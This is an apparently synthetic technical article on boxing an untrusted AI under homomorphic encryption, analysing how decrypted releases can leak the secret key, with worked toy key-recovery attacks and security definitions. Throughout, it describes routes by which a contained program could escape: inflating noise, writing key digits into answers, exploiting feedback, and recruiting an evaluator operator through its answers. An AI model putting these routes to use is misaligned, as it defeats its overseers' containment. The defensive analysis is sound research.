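# Limiting key leakage when an untrusted AI runs under homomorphic encryption

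## Running a program under encryption, and how a decrypted result can give away the key

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Ordinary encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, a string of numbers that looks random to anyone without the secret key. Until someone decrypts it, the ciphertext is useful for little besides storing and sending. A homomorphic scheme adds procedures that work on the ciphertexts themselves. Given encryptions of 4 and 5, a machine without the key can produce an encryption of 9 or 20 without learning any of these numbers. A scheme that allows unlimited additions and multiplications is called fully homomorphic. It can run any program with a fixed running time, because such a program can be converted into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Cryptographers had looked for a fully homomorphic scheme since 1978, and Craig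 Gentry built the first in 2009.

Most applications of homomorphic encryption protect data from the machine that processes it. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) describes a server that runs a machine-learning model on a client's encrypted data without learning the inputs or the model's conclusion, which only the client's key can decrypt. Homomorphic encryption can also protect people from a program. An AI system that nobody can certify as safe can run in encrypted form on a machine without the key, and nothing it computes is readable until somebody decrypts it. Somebody has to decrypt some of the output for the system to be useful, and the decrypted result contains whatever the AI has put into it. Under some conditions, the result also helps outsiders work out the secret key, which lets them read everything else encrypted under it.

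### Christiano's encrypted box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2010) described how such a box might work. In his scenario, a developer has a self-improving AI but no proof that it is harmless, and wants it only to write the code of a second AI, which a mechanical test can certify as friendly. The developer encrypts the program together with all the data it may need and runs it for a limited time. The program writes its answer, still encrypted, to an output channel. The developer then deletes the program and runs a checker on the answer without decrypting it. The checker's verdict is a single encrypted bit, which somebody with the key decrypts. If the verdict is negative, the process stops. If it is positive, the certified AI runs, also under encryption, and the key is used to decrypt only its output.

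Commenters criticized the friendliness test more than the box, and Christiano agreed that such a test is probably very hard to build. The box doesn't need one, because it can be used for any question whose answer a machine can check. Christiano's example was finding a short program that correctly predicts some physical data. He wanted the checker to be simple enough for its builders to verify, and the AI to interact with it only through a single string of bits of an agreed length.

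The *program* is the untrusted AI that runs in encrypted form, and the *evaluator* is the machine that runs it on ciphertexts without the secret key. The *key holder* is the person, device or group that has the secret key and decrypts results. An *observer* is anyone who sees the ciphertexts and published results and might work out the key from them, including anyone who operates or breaks into the evaluator. A *round* consists of encrypted input, encrypted computation and at most one *release*, which is a decrypted result that becomes visible outside the box. A refusal to answer is also a release. The *transcript* is everything visible from all releases so far, including refusals, lengths and timing.

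Christiano argues by contradiction that the box is safe. If the encrypted program could affect the outside world in a way that some efficient test detects, the same test would distinguish an encrypted run of this program from an encrypted run of a harmless one. A secure scheme makes it infeasible to distinguish two encryptions without the key, so no such effect exists unless someone has broken the scheme.

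This argument applies only to observers who lack the key, and Christiano requires that the program run "sufficiently isolated from the private key". Anyone who has the key can decrypt every ciphertext on the evaluator. That includes the answer that passed the check, every answer that failed it, and every intermediate state of the program, along with anything the program may have written for a reader. A key that leaks late therefore removes the protection from all earlier rounds, because it decrypts old copies of the evaluator's memory as easily as recent ones.

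A commenter on the post worried that the program might send signals through its pattern of branches, which the evaluator's operators could watch. Fully encrypted evaluation has no such pattern, because the evaluator runs a fixed circuit, touches every input and produces an output of preset length. If the key holder decrypts a "finished" flag to stop early, however, that flag is a release like any other. The same commenter noted that the same key decrypts both good and bad answers, so nothing in the encryption stops a curious key holder from looking at a bad one.

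A separate objection to homomorphic encryption is its computational overhead. The forum essay *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) puts this overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the computation needed without encryption, and therefore judges the approach impractical for the foreseeable future.

Christiano considered one way the key could escape. A computation that involves the key gives off radiation, and a sufficiently capable AI might recover the key from sensor data. The decrypted results can also leak the key, even if the AI has no sensors. Understanding how requires knowing what a ciphertext is made of.

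### Ciphertexts and their noise

Ko covers four widely used fully homomorphic schemes, with the names TFHE, BFV, BGV and CKKS. All of them rest on a problem called learning with errors, or on a close relative of it. The secret key is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and all arithmetic is modulo some number q, which means that only the remainder after division by q counts. To encrypt a message m, one picks a random list a of the same length and a small random number e, and computes

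b = ⟨a, s⟩ + Δm + e (mod q).

Here ⟨a, s⟩ stands for a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, and Δ is a fixed scaling factor that spaces the possible messages apart. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), and the small number e is its *noise*. Decryption subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ from b, which leaves Δm + e, and then rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ. As Ko points out, rounding removes the noise only if e is smaller than Δ/2. Larger noise corrupts the message.

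As a toy example, let q = 97 and let the key be s = (3, 5). With Δ = 24, the messages 0, 1, 2 and 3 are encoded as 0, 24, 48 and 72. Encrypting the message 1 with a = (10, 7) and noise −3 gives ⟨a, s⟩ = 10·3 + 7·5 = 65 and b = 65 + 24 − 3 = 86. The key holder decrypts by computing 86 − 65 = 21. The nearest multiple of 24 is 24, so the message is 1. A second encryption of 1, with a = (4, 20) and noise 6, has ⟨a, s⟩ = 112, which is 15 modulo 97, so b = 15 + 24 + 6 = 45. Decryption gives 45 − 15 = 30, which also rounds to 24.

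The noise protects the key. Without it, every ciphertext with a known message would give an exact linear equation in the entries of the key. Regev (2009), working modulo 2, notes that Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by adding and subtracting them, can solve the error-free problem with a number of equations proportional to n. With noise, adding equations also adds their errors, which build up until they drown out the information about the key. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the noisy equations when n is in the hundreds or thousands. The toy case illustrates only the algebra, because n is 2 and anyone can try all 97 × 97 = 9,409 keys.

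Adding two ciphertexts entry by entry adds their messages. The two toy ciphertexts sum to a = (14, 27) and b = 131, which is 34 modulo 97. Before rounding, decryption gives 51, which is 48 plus the combined noise of −3 + 6 = 3, so the message is correctly recovered as 2. If the evaluator had added the second ciphertext to itself, the noise would have grown to 12 and the value before rounding would be 60. That is exactly halfway between 48 (message 2) and 72 (message 3), so rounding could not distinguish the two messages.

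*Quantum Blind Rotation for Fast Functional Bootstrapping* (2024) describes noise growth as linear under addition and exponential under multiplication. Multiplication also requires an *evaluation key*, which the key holder makes once and publishes. The decryption formula b − ⟨a, s⟩ is linear in the key, so the product of two such formulas contains products sᵢsⱼ of key entries, and the evaluator uses the evaluation key to bring the result back to the ordinary form. In that paper's scheme, the evaluation key consists of encryptions of the entries sᵢ, of the products sᵢsⱼ, and of their multiples by powers of two.

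In a long computation, noise would soon make the result impossible to decrypt correctly if the evaluator could not reduce it. Gentry's solution was *bootstrapping*, in which the evaluator runs the decryption procedure, including subtraction and rounding, on a noisy ciphertext under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message, with noise only from the bootstrapping itself, and the evaluator learns nothing. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes the same use of an encrypted private key across the current families of schemes. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) explains that in TFHE, one bootstrapping operation can both refresh the ciphertext and compute a function of the message, provided that it happens before the noise reaches Δ/2.

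A sizable AI program performs many multiplications, which in practice requires bootstrapping, so the evaluator's disk must hold an encrypted copy of the secret key. The security of encrypting a key under itself rests on an additional assumption, called circular security. Cryptographers know of no attack that exploits this in the common schemes, but they have found it hard to prove that none exists.

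BGV, BFV and TFHE are *exact schemes*: decryption ends with the rounding step, which removes the noise and returns the message. CKKS is an *approximate scheme*, which skips the rounding and returns the message with the noise still in it. Li and Micciancio (2021) explain in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that measurements and statistics already contain small errors, so an application can treat the noise as part of that error. Without the large scaling factor that exact results require, the noise grows much more slowly, so the evaluator can compute much further before bootstrapping, or avoid it altogether. This saves considerable computation for neural networks, which tolerate imprecise arithmetic well.

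### Two releases and the toy key

Suppose now that the two toy ciphertexts are the results of two rounds, and that the key holder publishes the values before rounding, as an approximate scheme would. In the first round the observer sees a = (10, 7) and b = 86 on the evaluator, and then sees the release, 21. The observer does not know the key (3, 5) and calls its entries x and y. Decryption is the subtraction of 10x + 7y from 86, and the outcome was 21. Hence

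10x + 7y = 86 − 21 = 65 (mod 97).

This equation is exact. The noise has dropped out, because it was present both in b and in the release. One equation does not determine two unknowns, but for each of the 97 possible values of y it leaves a single possible x, so the 9,409 candidate keys have shrunk to 97. In the second round the observer sees a = (4, 20), b = 45 and the release 30, and writes down

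4x + 20y = 45 − 30 = 15 (mod 97).

Multiplying the first equation by 4 and the second by 10, then subtracting, eliminates x and leaves 75y = 84 (mod 97). The only solution is y = 5. The first equation then becomes 10x = 30, so x = 3. The observer has recovered the whole key from two rounds in which the program returned "1" and everyone followed the protocol.

Li and Micciancio describe the general attack this way. The observer subtracts the approximate result from b, collects n such equations and solves them. The attack works for any message and any length of computation, as long as the observer has the final ciphertext and its decryption. Practical schemes are even easier to attack because they use polynomials instead of lists of numbers. A single ciphertext then supplies n equations, often enough to recover the complete key from one released result. Li and Micciancio recovered keys this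 way from all the main open-source implementations of CKKS, whose developers have since added countermeasures.

The team behind PALISADE, one of those software libraries, stressed that the weakness matters when decrypted results go to anyone who isn't completely trusted. A customer who decrypts results at home and keeps them there is not at risk. The weakness normally does matter for an encrypted AI, because people run the program to use its answers, and some who see the answers may also have access to the evaluator.

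If the key holder rounds each result before releasing it, they publish 1 both times instead of 21 or 30. From the first ciphertext, the observer can compute 86 − 24 = 62 and conclude that 10x + 7y is about 62, with an error of at most 11 if the noise is below Δ/2. The second ciphertext similarly shows that 4x + 20y is about 21, with the same margin. Of the 9,409 keys, 529 satisfy both conditions. An observer who already knew that the messages would be 1 could have written down the same approximations before any decryption. They are learning-with-errors equations with the noise still in them, and the scheme already assumes that nobody can solve these at full size. Li and Micciancio prove more generally that, for exact schemes, seeing the decrypted result gives no extra power to an observer who knows the inputs and the computation, because that observer can work out the correct result alone.

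The proof requires the decrypted result to be correct, except with negligible probability. If a long computation had raised the noise in the first toy ciphertext to 14, b would be 65 + 24 + 14 = 103, which is 6 modulo 97, and the key holder would compute 6 − 65 = 38 (mod 97). The nearest multiple of 24 is 48, so the release would be 2. An observer who knows that the correct answer was 1 could infer that the noise was at least 12. If the noise in this computation can range from −20 to 20, the ciphertext alone limits 10x + 7y to 41 consecutive values. The error in the release narrows these to the nine from 59 to 67, which include the true value, 65. A correct answer would also have been informative, because it would have ruled out noise values beyond about 12 in either direction. The observer learns nothing from a correct decryption only if the noise can never reach Δ/2.

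### The message and the key

A release can thus carry both the program's message and *key leakage*. The message is the content that the checker let through. It may be true or false, useful or manipulative, and its amount is easy to bound, since a one-bit answer carries at most one bit of it. Key leakage is the help that the transcript gives an observer in finding the secret key. In the toy case, the release 21 consists of a message part, 24, and noise, −3. The ciphertext is visible, so anyone who knows the message and the noise can subtract both from b to get ⟨a, s⟩.

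The checker controls only the first of these. It examines the program's answer while it is still encrypted, when it cannot detect the noise, and it would have approved both toy answers. Even if the checker has fixed the answer as "1", an approximate decryption still adds a remainder that the checker did not examine.

A program can still influence the remainder without knowing anything about the key. Ko shows that multiplying a ciphertext by a known number Λ multiplies its noise by Λ. When two ciphertexts are multiplied, the noise of each likewise grows with the message in the other. A program that uses large intermediate values where small ones would do can therefore produce a noisier result. In an exact scheme with too little room for noise, this might push the result towards the point where rounding fails.

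A decrypted message can contain the secret key itself, because the evaluation key includes encryptions of the secret key's entries, and the evaluator can process these like any other ciphertexts. If someone feeds them to the program as input, by mistake or on purpose, the program can compute with the digits of the secret key and write them into its answer. Rounding does not remove these digits, because they are part of the message.

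Key leakage accumulates over many rounds because every equation or inequality an observer extracts is about the same key s until the key holder changes it. The observer can combine a new one with one from months earlier. The messages don't accumulate this way, since each concerns only the question asked in that round. In the toy example, two releases cut the number of candidate keys from 9,409 to 97 and then to one, although the second revealed no more than the first. Even partial knowledge helps the observer, since each condition on the key leaves fewer candidates to search.

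For any fixed q of at least 2 (here a count of decryptions, not the modulus), Li and Micciancio also construct an approximate scheme that is secure for q decryptions and completely broken at q + 1. Its decryption procedure adds to each result a small number that encodes one of q + 1 shares of the secret key. Any q shares look random, but all q + 1 together reveal the key. The scheme has no practical use and exists only to show that two definitions of security are not equivalent, but it means that proving an approximate scheme secure for q decryptions does not guarantee security after one more.

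## Defining who chooses, who sees and what counts as leakage

Judging whether a box leaks its key requires stating what the program can influence and what the observer can see. These assumptions determine which security definition the scheme must meet.

The program controls its data, meaning every value it stores, computes or writes into its answer. Whether it also controls the circuit depends on how the builders run it. If they compile the program into its own circuit, whoever designed the program has also chosen the circuit. They can instead encrypt the program's code and let the evaluator run it on a fixed, public interpreter, which is a circuit that reads and executes encrypted instructions. The program then cannot change the circuit.

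A program may also control whether and when it answers, for instance through a "finished" flag. The key holder can prevent this by decrypting one fixed-length value, which may be "no answer", at the end of every round.

Builders should assume that the observer sees the evaluation key and the circuit as well as the ciphertexts and the published answers. Someone who copies the evaluator's disk today can combine its contents with answers published next year, so keeping the ciphertexts private during the run is not enough.

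The builders also have to record whether earlier releases come back into the box as input, either through an automatic loop or through a person who reads one answer and writes the next question with it in mind.

### The two games

Cryptographers express such assumptions as a game between an attacker and a challenger who has the secret key. The standard game for encryption is IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. It has four steps:

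1. The challenger generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger secretly sets a bit b to 0 or 1, encrypts m_b and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's *advantage* is the difference between its probability of guessing 1 when b is 0 and its probability of guessing 1 when b is 1. Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the security level rises.

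The challenger never decrypts anything in this game, so a proof of IND-CPA security does not show that a box that publishes results is secure. Li and Micciancio added decryption in a game they called IND-CPA-D. The challenger again fixes b for the whole game, but the attacker can now make three kinds of request, as often as it likes and in any order. The challenger records the results in a table with rows of the form (m₀, m₁, c).

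- *Encrypt.* The attacker submits a pair (m₀, m₁). The challenger encrypts m_b, adds a row with both messages and the ciphertext c, and returns c.
- *Evaluate.* The attacker names a function g and some existing rows. The challenger runs g on their ciphertexts, returns the new ciphertext, and adds a row with the two results that g would give on the left-hand and the right-hand messages.
- *Decrypt.* The attacker names a row. If its two messages are equal, the challenger decrypts the ciphertext and returns the result. Otherwise the challenger refuses.

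The condition on decryption excludes trivial wins. Suppose the attacker submits the pair (4, 5). Decrypting the resulting ciphertext would reveal b, so the challenger refuses. The attacker can still have the function "is the number greater than 3?" evaluated and the result decrypted, because the function gives 1 for both numbers. An exact result of 1 doesn't help the attacker, but a decrypted value of 1.0003 for one message and 0.9998 for the other might.

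Li and Micciancio let the attacker choose functions because real users of encrypted services do. In their example, hospitals upload encrypted patient records to a cloud service, and an investigator requests statistics and receives the decrypted result. Even if the service checks that each query is legitimate and reveals nothing about individual patients, the result can still expose the key to the whole database. The checker in Christiano's box is in a similar position.

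To apply the game to the box, let m₀ be a harmless program and m₁ a dangerous one that gives the same answers in every round. If the scheme is IND-CPA-D secure, an observer with all the ciphertexts and answers cannot tell which program ran. This extends Christiano's argument, which covers observers of the encrypted run, to observers who also read the released answers. But when the answers differ, the difference is part of the message, and the game does not limit what a message may reveal. The game also does not model timing, so the builders must account for it separately.

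### Recovering the key and learning less than the key

*Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative definition, KR-D, that counts only complete key recovery as a failure. The attacker can make the same requests but must output the secret key. This is a weaker standard than IND-CPA-D, because anyone who recovers the key can decrypt a challenge ciphertext and learn b. Every IND-CPA-D secure scheme therefore also resists key recovery. A scheme that resists key recovery may still not be IND-CPA-D secure, since it might leak half the key or let an attacker read certain ciphertexts without finding the key.

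*IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) treats both notions as security goals for approximate schemes. Li and Micciancio advise designers to aim for IND-CPA-D, even though their attack recovers the whole key. Their advice suits the box, because an observer who can read the program's stored memory has defeated the encryption, with or without the key. KR-D is still useful for describing attacks, because recovering the key is stronger evidence against a scheme than only distinguishing two messages.

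### Why correct answers reveal nothing about the key

Li and Micciancio showed that an exact scheme is IND-CPA secure if and only if it is IND-CPA-D secure. IND-CPA-D security immediately implies IND-CPA security, because an IND-CPA attacker is an IND-CPA-D attacker who makes a single encryption request and no other requests.

For the other direction, suppose that some attacker A wins the IND-CPA-D game. The proof constructs an attacker B that wins the ordinary IND-CPA game, where no decryption is available, by running A and answering its requests. B has the public key and the evaluation key, so it can encrypt and evaluate, and it keeps the table of messages. When A requests a decryption, B looks up the row and returns the message if the two messages there are equal. Otherwise it refuses. B doesn't need the secret key because the correct answer is already in the table. B therefore wins whenever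 A does, which contradicts IND-CPA security.

A may submit many pairs, but B has only one challenge, so the proof handles the pairs one at a time. For a chosen position i, B encrypts the right-hand message in every earlier pair and the left-hand message in every later pair, and uses its own challenge for pair i. Moving i through all the positions turns a game with b = 0 into a game with b = 1 step by step. If A can distinguish these two games, it must be able to distinguish the games before and after some step, and B wins the ordinary game at that step.

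The argument fails if the real decryption can differ from the message in the table, as in an approximate scheme or an exact scheme with too much noise. Li and Micciancio's definition of correctness allows only a negligible chance of error, so their lemma is sound. Cheon and colleagues corrected the conclusion many people drew from it, that exact schemes are immune in practice. They point out that nearly all competitive implementations use heuristic estimates of their error rates and have a noticeable chance of wrong decryption in exchange for speed.

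Cheon and colleagues also quantify the condition by showing that the advantages in the two games differ by at most about pQ, where p is the chance that a decrypted result is wrong and Q is the number of decryptions. They match this bound with a simple attack. The attacker encrypts the pair (true, false), then the pair (false, false), and computes the AND of the two ciphertexts. The result should be false for either value of b, so the challenger decrypts it. But if the second ciphertext wrongly behaves as "true", the AND returns the first message and reveals b. The attacker can also replace the second ciphertext with N ciphertexts of (false, false), combine all the AND results with a single OR, and request one decryption. Its chance of guessing b is then about 1/2 + Np/2 when Np is small, where p is now the error probability of each of the N ciphertexts.

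Counting a box's releases can therefore greatly underestimate the risk. An AI program may perform billions of encrypted operations before it releases one bit, and an error in any of them might affect that bit. Cheon and colleagues report a failure probability of around 2⁻⁴⁰ per bootstrapping for the default settings of TFHE-rs, an open-source library, and around 2⁻¹⁷ for Concrete-python, a compiler built on it. At 2⁻⁴⁰, a run with 2³⁰ (about a billion) bootstrappings has roughly a one in a thousand chance of at least one failure. At 2⁻¹⁷, about one in every 131,000 bootstrappings would fail. A customer may not mind an occasional wrong answer, but an observer who collects enough of them can recover the secret key, as Cheon and colleagues did.

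Making errors rare enough can require larger parameters, which lengthen ciphertexts and slow computation. Bernard, Joye and colleagues (2025) note in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* that the two games are equivalent under perfect correctness, but that schemes with a negligible failure probability can need much larger parameters for IND-CPA-D than for IND-CPA.

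A low failure rate for a single operation may not be enough for security either. Liu and Wang (2025) present an attack that works even when the failure probability of bootstrapping is negligible. They say that changing one step of the procedure blocks the attack with almost no overhead. They also argue that IND-CPA-D is too weak for some applications even when the attacker is only passive, and propose an extended version "with randomness". A builder who relies on the equivalence should therefore check that its assumptions match the real system, including what the observer knows about the random choices made during encryption.

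### A program on a fixed interpreter

The IND-CPA-D attacker combines powers that the box divides between the program and the observer. With a fixed interpreter and an observer who doesn't interfere with the evaluator, the division looks like this:

| | IND-CPA-D attacker | Program | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages under encryption | chooses all | chooses the data it computes | chooses only the questions it may submit |
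| Circuits | chooses all | chooses none | chooses none |
| Ciphertexts | sees all | sees none | sees all |
| Decrypted results | sees all permitted ones | sees those that return as input | sees all published ones |

A scheme that withstands the attacker in the first column also withstands the program and the observer working together, provided that every ciphertext comes from honest encryption and evaluation. The builders can therefore rely on an IND-CPA-D proof without assessing how well the two could coordinate. The program's weaker position matters when such a proof is unavailable or impractical.

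The interpreter's main benefit is that its builders can analyse one circuit thoroughly. Suppose each step fetches an instruction, carries it out, writes the result to memory and bootstraps everything it has written. The builders need to bound the noise of one step, for all possible data, and show that it stays below the limit for correct rounding. The same bound then applies to every step, because each starts from freshly bootstrapped ciphertexts. If the program could choose its own circuit, it could exceed this bound by adding a thousand ciphertexts where the builders expected two, or by skipping a bootstrapping.

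The interpreter also keeps the program secret, because the program enters as encrypted data and has the same protection as any other message. Li and Micciancio's basic game assumes the attacker knows the circuit, and if the program were compiled into its own circuit, whoever operates the evaluator could see it.

Smart observes in *Randomization in FHE and TFHE* that the IND-CPA-D attacker chooses the messages and functions, but the challenger picks the random numbers used in encryption. Smart concludes that the game really describes secret-key encryption, where only the key holder can encrypt. This is accurate if the key holder encrypts the program and every question. If outsiders encrypt their own questions with a public key, they can pick unusual randomness, and the builders need a stronger version of the game. TFHE-rs offers protection for this case through a function, described in Zama's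 *Ciphertexts Rerandomization*, that gives input ciphertexts fresh randomness before a predefined program uses them.

### When noise still depends on the data

Even when the circuit is fixed, a program can raise the noise by computing with large numbers. Encoding everything as bits mostly prevents this, since no message is then larger than 1.

The program can also make noise values depend on one another. An interpreter cannot look up an encrypted address directly, so it might multiply every memory cell by an encrypted selector, which is 1 for the requested cell and 0 for all the others, and add up the products. The noise of the requested cell passes into the result, while the zeros suppress the noise of the other cells. When an instruction later adds two registers, their noise is largely unrelated if the program loaded them from different cells, but shared if it loaded both from the same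 cell. The circuit is identical in both cases, and the encrypted addresses used by the program determine which case occurs.

Many noise estimates assume that the noise in different ciphertexts is independent. Let the noise in each ciphertext have standard deviation σ, a measure of its typical size. Adding two ciphertexts with independent noise gives a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Adding a ciphertext to itself gives 2σ, because the two errors are identical and cannot cancel. Cheon and colleagues identify this difference as the gap between the noise estimates in most current implementations and the noise an attacker can produce.

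The gap widens quickly with repetition. After 20 successive doublings, an estimate that assumes independence gives noise of about 2¹⁰σ, or 1,024σ, but the actual noise is 2²⁰σ, slightly more than a million σ. Suppose the scheme decrypts correctly as long as the noise stays below 32,768σ. The estimate puts that limit 32 standard deviations away, which would make errors practically impossible. The typical noise is actually 32 times the limit, so decryption will often fail.

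An average-case estimate assumes that nobody is trying to make the noise large. It can be accurate for ordinary data but unreliable for an untrusted program, which selects its own data and may deliberately select the rare cases that produce large noise. Testing the interpreter on sample programs would not expose the problem unless one of the samples also selected such cases. Repeating the run does not average out the extra noise either, because the program can make the same choice every time.

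Cheon and colleagues add that heuristic estimates sometimes assign probabilities to steps that involve no randomness. Once the input ciphertexts are fixed, the evaluator's additions and multiplications often have only one possible outcome. The "probability" of an error then describes how often it would occur across typical inputs, and a program that finds an input that causes an error can reuse it. A bound that holds for every permitted input avoids this problem. In the interpreter above, bootstrapping after each step also helps, because shared noise can build up only within one step.

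### Limits on the number and order of requests

Li and Micciancio defined weaker versions of their game for systems that restrict what an attacker can do. In (q, ℓ)-IND-CPA-D, the attacker can make at most q decryption requests and at most ℓ requests for encryption or evaluation. Ordinary IND-CPA is the case q = 0 and ℓ = 1. For exact schemes with negligible error, all these versions are equivalent. For approximate schemes, the definition keeps getting stricter as q grows, since for every q of at least 2 some scheme is secure against q decryption requests but not q + 1. Li and Micciancio left open whether security against ℓ encryption or evaluation requests implies security against ℓ + 1.

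These versions correspond to choices that a box's builders can enforce. For example, a key holder who replaces the key after 50 releases needs a proof of security for q = 50.

Li and Micciancio also consider when the attacker chooses its requests. An *adaptive* attacker chooses each request after seeing the replies to earlier ones. A *non-adaptive* attacker sees the public keys, then submits all its messages, computations and decryption requests at once, before receiving any replies. Applications that collect and encrypt all their inputs before any computation begins fall between these extremes.

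Li and Micciancio construct an approximate scheme that is secure against non-adaptive attackers but fails completely against an adaptive one after two decryptions. The key holder has a secret scrambling function F, and applying F twice restores the original number. Decryption adds a small error to each result. The error encodes F(key) if the message is 0, and F(m) for any other message m. An adaptive attacker can therefore learn F(key) from the decryption of 0, then encrypt F(key) as the next message and learn the key from its decryption.

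If releases return to the box, a program that only copies its input to its output is enough to break this scheme. In round one, the question is 0, and the release reveals F(key), which looks like a random number. Somebody then submits this number as the question for round two. The program copies it, and decryption adds F(F(key)), which is the key itself. The observer subtracts the known message to get the key. A non-adaptive attacker would have to choose F(key) as the second question before seeing it, which amounts to guessing a random number. Li and Micciancio stress that the scheme is artificial, but the attack only requires that an answer be submitted as the next question.

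### What cutting feedback achieves

A box comes close to the non-adaptive game if its operators write all their questions in advance and publish nothing until the last round has finished. The program's encrypted memory still carries its earlier computations from round to round, but the program receives no information about what the key holder saw on decryption. Operators who need follow-up questions can work in batches. If they divide 100 rounds into ten batches and publish only at the end of each, the program and the observer have nine chances to react instead of 99.

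Feedback is particularly valuable to an attack because the observer and the program have access to different information. In TFHE, part of the error in bootstrapping comes from rounding the numbers in the ciphertext, and Cheon and colleagues point out that anyone who sees the ciphertext can compute these rounding errors. An observer could use them to judge which ciphertexts are closer to failing. The program can't do this because it has no access to the ciphertexts. But an observer who can influence the next question can tell the program which stored value to reuse, and the wording of an innocent-looking question might carry this hint.

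Many attacks need no feedback, though. The observer can collect the equations that break CKKS from ordinary releases, without ever replying. The AND-and-OR attack on exact schemes follows a list of requests fixed in advance. An AI system may know from published papers how the common libraries handle noise, and could plan a whole series of noisy computations before the first round. Cutting feedback prevents the system from correcting that plan when it fails.

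The separation is also less complete with approximate schemes, because their noise is part of the values the program computes on. A program with two separate encryptions of the same number can subtract one from the other to get the difference of their noise, then amplify that difference and let its later behaviour depend on it. In an exact scheme that works correctly, the subtraction gives zero. But if errors occur during the computation, a program that stores a value twice and compares the copies can detect them and report them in its answer. The requirement of negligible error must therefore cover the whole run, including operations that never lead to a decryption.

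### Definitions for one application

The full IND-CPA-D game allows any circuit the scheme supports, and parameters that are safe for all of them can be impractically large. The conference talk abstract *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Black Alps, 2024) says that researchers disagree about how to achieve IND-CPA-D in practice, and that most proposals turn out to be either broken or impractical.

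Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, respond by limiting the security game to a specified application. The builders first describe the application, including the circuits it will run and the range of its inputs. Key generation uses this description to set the parameters, and the attacker can request only computations that fit it. This allows smaller parameters, because the noise needs to stay within bounds only for the permitted computations. They wrote the paper partly in reply to a key-recovery attack on CKKS that exploited average-case noise estimates. They argued that the attackers had set the parameters for one circuit and then run another, which the library was never meant to support.

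The approach suits a box with a fixed interpreter unusually well, because the builders know from the start the only circuit it will run. But if the description of the inputs says that values stay between −1 and 1, or that the two operands of an addition have independent noise, the program may be able to violate that condition through its data alone. For each such condition, the builders need either a noise bound that doesn't depend on it or a step in the interpreter that enforces it, such as forcing every stored value back into the permitted range. An exact scheme that works on bits needs fewer of these steps.

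Application-aware security and the unrestricted game, IND-CPA-D, both depend on someone to enforce their assumptions. The usual objection to application-aware security is that it moves the burden to whoever enforces the restriction, and this is sound. A library can document which circuits are safe, but it cannot stop a user from running a different one. In the box, the evaluator runs the circuit, and the observer may be the person who operates the evaluator. The key holder receives only the final ciphertext, and a ciphertext from a forbidden circuit looks like any other. IND-CPA-D also needs enforcement, because it assumes that every ciphertext sent for decryption comes from honest encryption and evaluation. Neither definition covers an attacker who can submit ciphertexts of its own making. Canard and colleagues note that the common schemes are trivially insecure against such an attacker,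 even though stronger definitions are achievable with added proofs of correct computation. Application-aware security requires checking not only that the evaluation was honest, but also that it used the specified circuit on inputs within the specified limits.

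## Making sure only permitted ciphertexts reach the key

A ciphertext doesn't show which computation produced it, so the key holder needs another way to check its origin before decrypting it. The other defences depend on this check. The key holder decides how much noise to add to a result using a noise bound for ciphertexts that the interpreter can produce. A decryption budget is calculated on the assumption that each release leaks no more than a permitted result would. Neither the bound nor the budget applies to a ciphertext made any other way.

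The evaluation key contains an encrypted copy of the secret key. In TFHE, the secret key can be as short as 630 bits, so someone who controls the evaluator could copy its encrypted bits into a 79-byte answer, and decrypting that answer would reveal the entire key. The attack uses only ordinary homomorphic operations, the noise stays low and the decryption is correct. A proof of IND-CPA-D security doesn't cover this attack, because in that security game the attacker only receives decryptions of results computed from messages it has submitted for encryption.

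The program has no access to the ciphertexts, so it can't by itself get an unpermitted one to the key. It needs help from someone who operates the evaluator or has broken into it, and it might recruit that person through its released answers.

### Decrypting arbitrary ciphertexts

The IND-CPA game has two stronger versions for attackers who make their own ciphertexts. In IND-CCA1, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted until it receives the challenge. In IND-CCA2, it can continue afterwards with any ciphertext except the challenge. No homomorphic scheme can be IND-CCA2 secure, because the attacker can add an encryption of zero to the challenge and have the sum decrypted, which is a different ciphertext of the same message.

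Most schemes fail IND-CCA1 as well. Chenal and Tang (2014), in *On Key Recovery Attacks against Existing Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, recovered complete secret keys at about one bit per decryption. One of the schemes they attacked puts the message in the lowest binary digit, so decryption computes b − ⟨a, s⟩ modulo q and returns 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd.

Suppose such a scheme uses the toy modulus 97 and key (3, 5). The attacker submits a = (−1, 0) and b = 0. Decryption computes 0 + 3 = 3 and returns 1, which is the last binary digit of the first key entry. For the next digit, the attacker wants decryption to compute (3 − 1)/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. The attacker therefore submits a = (−49, 0) and b = −49. Decryption computes −49 + 147 = 98, which reduces to 1, and returns 1. Each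 further digit takes one more query. Numbers below 97 have at most seven binary digits, so 14 queries reveal both entries. A key with 1,024 entries of 32 bits each would take about 33,000 queries.

Chenal and Tang found attacks of this kind on most of the schemes then available, including BGV without bootstrapping. They named one exception, a modified scheme by Loftus and colleagues. The survey *On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes* (2022) later listed that scheme as insecure even under IND-CPA. The survey grouped the published schemes by underlying mathematical problem and found that an attacker with decryption queries could break every one, using a known attack, an extension of one, or a new attack.

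The survey considered only schemes without bootstrapping because it regarded the others as insecure against an attacker that can have any ciphertext decrypted. Bootstrapping requires an encryption of the secret key, which such an attacker can submit for decryption. This attack works if decryption accepts every ciphertext, but a scheme can instead refuse those that lack a suitable proof of origin.

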